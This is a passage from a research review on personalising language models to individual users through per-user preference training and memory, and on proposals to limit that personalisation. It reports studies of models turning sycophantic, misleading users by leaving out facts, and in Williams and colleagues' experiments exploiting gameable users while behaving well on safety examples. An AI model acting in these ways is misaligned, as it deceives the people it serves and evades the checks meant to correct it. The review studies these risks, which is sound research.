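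The effect of a user's choices on the model is the best-tested link. The evidence includes the experiments on P-DPO and FSPO, and *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), which describes a method that learns from a user's ordinary conversations. The adapted model won more than 85% of comparisons with its earlier version after 50 interactions, and more than 95% after 200. When the user's preferences changed, the model reversed what it had learned. A personalised model can therefore adapt when a user changes their mind, provided that their new choices reveal the change.

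The effect of responses on preferences is much less certain. The experiments on agreeable chatbots suggest that responses affect political opinions in the short term. Preferences about how an AI should behave seem more stable. Kirk and colleagues found that daily use of language models among PRISM's returning participants rose from 5% to 32% over two years, yet their stated preferences hardly changed. However, those participants had not been using a model trained on their own choices.

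Kirk and colleagues also observed a small feedback loop between user and model within conversations. When a model's sycophancy score rose by one point, the user's score in the next turn was 0.057 points higher, with earlier scores held constant. A one-point rise in the user's score predicted a rise of 0.151 points in the model's. Multiplied together, these effects return less than 1% of the original rise, so the loop is too weak to escalate on its own during a conversation, though retraining between conversations could strengthen it.

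Williams and colleagues' manipulation experiments come closest to testing repeated rounds of feedback and retraining, but they used simulated users whose preferences never changed. Letting those preferences change might not solve the problem. In Kirk and colleagues' study, models became more sycophantic after a real user became more sycophantic, but less sycophantic after a simulated user did. A convincing test of the whole loop would probably need real people who use a model for months while it is retrained on their choices, and a comparison group whose model stays the same.

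## Proposals for limiting what is personalised

A model can adapt to its user in some respects and treat all users alike in others. Several researchers have proposed this kind of partial personalisation, and a few have tested ways of doing it.

### Where to draw the line

Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024) gave the first systematic account of the problem in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, which developed their preprint *Personalisation within bounds* (2023). They list benefits and risks side by side because the two are often hard to separate. A model that is very useful to someone may also make them dependent on it, and one that respects their values may reinforce their biases. The risks also depend on the method. Inferring people's traits from their behaviour makes unwanted profiling more likely, while learning from explicit ratings does more to amplify their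 existing preferences. Per-user pairs usually come from explicit choices, so amplification is the more relevant risk here.

Kirk and colleagues propose three tiers of limits, each bound by those above it. The first is the law, which rules out content such as incitement to genocide. Each developer then sets its own limits, so one company might let users create a far-left or far-right model while another allows only centrist positions. Users control whatever remains, such as reading level and style.

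These tiers work best for content that harms other people. Telling a user that their mediocre business plan is brilliant is legal, and few content policies would forbid it, so users can choose it unless the developer decides otherwise. Kirk and colleagues list bias reinforcement among the risks but give no specific rule for preventing it, and they don't estimate how likely any of the risks are.

In the 2026 position paper *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Cristina Gârbacea divides up the model's behaviour instead.

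| Treatment | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Personalise freely | Style, tone, length, format, level of expertise |
| Personalise with safeguards | Value-laden or sensitive topics, emotionally charged situations, vulnerable users |
| Keep the same for everyone | Factual accuracy, safety-critical information, content that harms third parties |

Gârbacea's principle is that behaviour which affects other people should be the same for all users. This doesn't clearly cover factual accuracy, because a false belief about one's own cholesterol, for example, mostly harms the person who holds it. A better reason for keeping facts the same is that people who ask factual questions usually want true answers.

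Gârbacea also proposes diversity constraints, which require a model to present a sufficient range of viewpoints while satisfying the user's preferences as far as it can. Gârbacea doesn't specify how to measure that range or how much is enough. When users ask for practical advice, a developer could measure useful-item recall and require the model to offer at least 70% of the answers that would be useful to the user. Political questions are harder because someone has to decide which views should be included.

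Pooled training has epistemic risks too. Gârbacea cites a study by Abdulhai and colleagues in which extensive use of language models was associated with a rise of nearly 70% in essays that stayed neutral on a contested question. This finding is a good reason not to treat the pooled model as a harmless default. But it doesn't show that pooling preferences caused the neutrality, since developers may also deliberately train models to be even-handed.

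Tolety, Mika and colleagues (2025) are much more pessimistic in *Personalization Methods Should Address Sycophancy Risks to Improve LLM Alignment*. They argue that naively maximising personalisation with current methods "will almost inevitably induce sycophantic behavior". They give the usual explanation, that models learn to agree because users reward it, and add that ordinary product metrics are enough to cause this, even without bad intentions.

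Tolety and colleagues' phrase "almost inevitably" goes beyond the evidence, since P-DPO was only very slightly more sycophantic than ordinary DPO among PRISM's returning participants. But they are describing a company that keeps optimising for satisfaction, which is closer to the setup of the manipulation experiments.

Tolety and colleagues also sort questions by risk. For questions with a verifiable answer, they would let only the style vary. Ambiguous questions are riskier because a model can emphasise whatever suits the user, and subjective ones are riskiest because there is no correct answer to check for sycophancy against. The risk from selective emphasis exposes a weakness in Gârbacea's scheme, which treats emphasis, like style and tone, as safe to adapt. In the experiments with agreeable chatbots, it was the one-sided facts that made people's attitudes more extreme. A model could therefore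 mislead its user by leaving facts out, even if everything it says is accurate.

Tolety and colleagues suggest letting users adjust how much a model adapts, penalising excessive agreement in training, and using population norms to teach a model when not to adapt. They tested none of these. Results from Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that discouraging agreement is difficult. They trained one model to prefer neutral responses, and it took an explicit stance on fewer than 1% of statements in which users said they intended to do harm. Yet it accepted the user's framing and validated the user's feelings more often than a second model, which was trained on responses acceptable to everyone affected. The second model, however, was more likely than the untrained model to blame people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the right.

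### Answering first and adapting afterwards

In *Benchmarking and Improving LLM Robustness for Personalized Generation*, Okite, Deng and colleagues tested a way to prevent users' preferences from affecting factual answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions together with a relevant preference, such as a liking for short answers. The strongest models failed on 5% of the questions they had previously answered correctly, and Mistral 7B failed on 26%. One reason is that a model answering briefly may skip reasoning it needs. Asking models to reason step by step or criticise their own answers didn't reliably help.

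The Pref-Aligner method has two stages. One model answers the question without seeing the preference. A second model then receives the answer and the preference, and edits the answer only if necessary. The table gives the share of questions previously answered correctly on which the final response was wrong or ignored the preference.

| Model | Preference in prompt | Pref-Aligner |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 20.9% | 18.1% |
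| Llama 3 70B | 9.0% | 6.5% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 26.1% | 18.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 12.6% | 6.8% |

Okite and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 25%, although they also give it as 20%. In the table, failures fell by an average of 29%, or 4.6 percentage points.

The method reduced Llama 3 70B's rate of wrong answers from 5.6% to 1.1%, and the rate stayed almost as low when the researchers added irrelevant preferences. However, subtracting these rates from the totals in the table suggests that the share of answers that were correct but ignored the preference rose from 3.4% to 5.4%, possibly because the editing model was too cautious.

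Some of the original errors may also have been less serious than they seem, because models that received a preference more often left out the letter of their chosen option, which the researchers needed to mark the answer.

Separating the stages is harder when the content should depend on the user. If a vegetarian asks what to cook, the first model may write a recipe for beef stew, and light editing won't fix that. A two-stage system would still need something like Gârbacea's table to determine which preferences the first model can use.

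A developer could combine this method with per-user DPO by using a shared model to write the answer and a personalised model to edit it. Okite and colleagues put preferences in the prompt, so their results don't show whether the combination would work. An editing model trained on the choices of someone who dislikes being corrected might soften each correction so much that little of it remained.

### Personal information where it doesn't belong

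Another approach is to limit which facts about a user can influence a response. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,700 questions to test whether models with memory bring up personal information unnecessarily, agree too readily or keep repeating themselves. In one example, a user who often talks about cooking asks about the difference between HTTP and HTTPS. Adding memory lowered scores by 26% to 61%, depending on the model and the memory system.

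These percentages overstate the problem somewhat, because a model without memory can't mention irrelevant memories and so gets nearly full marks on that part of the test. The factual sycophancy results are more informative. Higher scores mean less sycophancy, and GPT-4o-mini scored 81 out of 100 without memory and between 38 and 44 with it.

Remembering a user's history and using it with restraint also seem to be separate abilities. On questions about the user's history, GPT-4o-mini scored 6 out of 100 with the memory system Mem0 and 78 with MEMOS, yet it overused personal information to a similar extent with both. Hu and colleagues found that models gave each word of the retrieved memories more than twice as much attention as each word of the question.

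Researchers tried five ways of checking or condensing memories before the model responded. The most effective raised scores by up to 20%, but often made the model worse at recalling facts about the user, by as much as 8.5%. Others preserved recall but raised scores by at most 6.7%.

In PersistBench, Pulipaka and colleagues also tested for "cross-domain leakage", in which a memory from one part of a user's life distorts an answer about another. The median model failed on 53% of these questions, and failure rates ranged from 4% for GPT-5.2 to 91% for a Qwen3 reasoning model. As with their sycophancy questions, the researchers had searched for cases that made models fail. They then compared ways of choosing which memories to include, and used another set of questions to check whether models still used helpful memories.

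| Memories the model receives | Leakage | Sycophancy | Failure to use helpful memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 50% | 88% | 20% |
| Only those with at least 60% similarity to the question | 0% | 14% | 97% |
| Those selected by another language model | 31% | almost unchanged | 27% |

The similarity threshold worked mainly by switching memory off. Selection by a language model reduced leakage but not sycophancy, probably because a user's mistaken belief is often relevant to the question, as with the parent who distrusts vaccines, so a relevance filter keeps it.

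Developers can instruct the model to take such a belief into account without treating it as evidence. Pulipaka and colleagues used an automated search to find a prompt that tells models to judge how relevant each memory is and never to treat a user's beliefs as facts. Telling models to ignore nearly all memories reduced failures but made the models less useful, and telling them to use memories freely did the opposite. Among the prompts between these extremes, only the optimised one was not beaten by another prompt on both sycophancy and usefulness. Developers could add a similar instruction to the prompts that FSPO and persona tailoring use, but Pulipaka and colleagues tested theirs only on models that had not been trained on the user's choices.

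### Limits built into the pairs

The same ideas could apply to preference pairs. The simplest is to let users choose between responses that make the same claims in different styles. To see why this might work, treat a response as a set of claims $c$ expressed in a wording $s$, so that its log-probability is $\log\pi(c\mid x)+\log\pi(s\mid c,x)$. If both responses make the same claims, the first term cancels from the DPO margin, which becomes

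$$\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(s_w\mid c,x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s_w\mid c,x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(s_l\mid c,x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s_l\mid c,x)}$$

Ideally, the loss then rewards only the preferred wording, but the same weights produce both the claims and the wording, so training on one can change the other. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite a finding by Ibrahim and colleagues that training models to be warm and friendly also made them more sycophantic. Tone is one of the things Gârbacea would let a model adapt freely, so even adapting tone carries some risk.

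Blank and colleagues recommend taking chosen and rejected responses from models that are about equally sycophantic, since DPO can pass a difference in sycophancy on to the trained model. With per-user pairs, a developer can't control which response the user will choose, but taking both from the same model would avoid the problem.

Li and colleagues tested P-DPO on P-SOUPS, whose simulated users differed in their preferences for expertise, length and tone. This was close to a trial of style-only pairs, but they did not ensure that both responses in a pair made the same claims, or measure whether the trained model became less accurate or more agreeable.

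A second option is to remove pairs in which the user chose a response that endorses a false claim. This would probably help least with the users who most need it. Suppose ten of someone's pairs each contain exactly one response that endorses a false claim, and the filter removes 80% of the pairs in which the user chose that response. If the user chose the endorsement six times, about one of those pairs survives, along with the four in which they preferred a correction, so the remaining data favour correction. If they chose the endorsement all ten times, two pairs survive and both favour it. DPO's optimum depends on the proportion of pairs that favour each response, so the optimal model still always endorses the claim, although having fewer examples may weaken the effect in practice.

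Reversing the labels would work better for the second user. If the filter switches the chosen and rejected responses in eight pairs, the data favour correction by eight to two. But those eight pairs would then record a preference the user doesn't have, so reversing the labels goes beyond declining to personalise.

Filtering has had mixed results on data without user identities. *Users as Annotators* (2025) reports that removing the choices of inattentive users improved DPO in simulations. But this selects for attention, and an attentive user can still prefer flattery. Blank and colleagues found that about 75,000 pairs, less than 30% of the original data, were enough to produce all the sycophancy they had observed. A filter for false claims would also miss this sycophancy, because the pairs contained almost no obvious examples of it. These tests do not show how well filtering would work with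 per-user DPO.

The third option is to add to every user's data a shared set of pairs that favour correcting false claims. Suppose a user has chosen agreement over correction in 19 of 20 relevant pairs. Adding 25 shared pairs makes the total 26 to 19 in favour of correction. If the two responses start out equally likely and beta is 0.1, the optimal model then prefers correction by about 23 to 1. With fewer than 18 shared pairs, it would still prefer agreement.

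Shared pairs work only if the model can't distinguish them from the user's own. In Williams and colleagues' experiments, adding general safety data did little to stop models from exploiting gameable users, because a model could behave well on the safety examples and badly with those users. Shared pairs should therefore carry each user's identifier and resemble that user's real questions. P-DPO's user-agnostic loss term doesn't meet this condition, because it uses a generic identifier and the same users' choices. Li and colleagues tested the term's effect on accuracy in ranking responses, but not on sycophancy. Shared pairs might also reduce the personalisation tax if they included examples of safe behaviour and sound reasoning.

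A developer could also apply the limits before asking the user anything. The stakeholder method that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested rejects any response that someone affected by the advice would find unacceptable. If users then chose among the remaining responses, their pairs would record preferences only within the limits, much as in Kirk and colleagues' tiers. This combination would be a new experiment, because the published method lets the user veto responses but doesn't train on which acceptable response each user prefers.

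### Who decides

All of these methods require someone to decide which preferences a model should ignore. The case for leaving this to users starts from how few people decide now. Kirk and colleagues note that alignment has typically relied on feedback from fewer than 100 people, following guidelines written by a few developers. It is hard to see why those people should decide how blunt a stranger's assistant may be, or which moral outlook it should respect. John Stuart Mill argued that society may restrict people's freedom only to prevent harm to others. By that principle, someone who wants only praise for their poems should be able to get it.

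Limits on personalisation can also serve some users badly. Luo, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization Meets Safety*, argue that safety depends on the user, since the same guidance on medication doses may suit one person and endanger another. They cite an evaluation in which giving models information about the user raised safety scores by 43.2%. This counts against Gârbacea's proposal to keep all safety-critical behaviour identical across users, although a model can adapt its warnings to each user while keeping the facts about the medicine the same.

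But a choice between two responses is a poor record of what someone wants overall. People may pick the more flattering answer each time and still not want an assistant that flatters them. They are also unlikely to notice what a personalised model has left out. The raters in the useful-item experiment hardly noticed such omissions. Tolety and colleagues reject the idea that users will abandon sycophantic products, pointing to social media and to employees who must use whichever model their company provides.

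Developers also have a commercial interest in where the limits are set. Tolety and colleagues describe personalisation as a "moat" that discourages customers from leaving, so a company may hesitate to limit something its customers enjoy. A model could set the limits instead, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues warn that their simulated stakeholders may reflect the model's stereotypes, and that the Reddit verdicts they used as a standard don't represent every culture. Gârbacea proposes setting the limits through public deliberation, having independent auditors check them, and giving users the right to inspect, correct and delete what a model has learned about them. That right is easier to provide for a written description of the user than for a P-DPO embedding, which people can't read.

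Users could decide some of what is personalised by stating in advance how they want to be treated. Gârbacea suggests that stated preferences should override learned ones, so someone could ask to be corrected whenever they are wrong, and the developer could discard or reverse any pair that conflicts with the request. A user who asks never to be corrected is a harder case. The developer has little reason to refuse this on matters of taste, but more reason to refuse on factual questions, particularly if the user will act on the answer in ways that affect other people, as a parent does when deciding whether to vaccinate a child.
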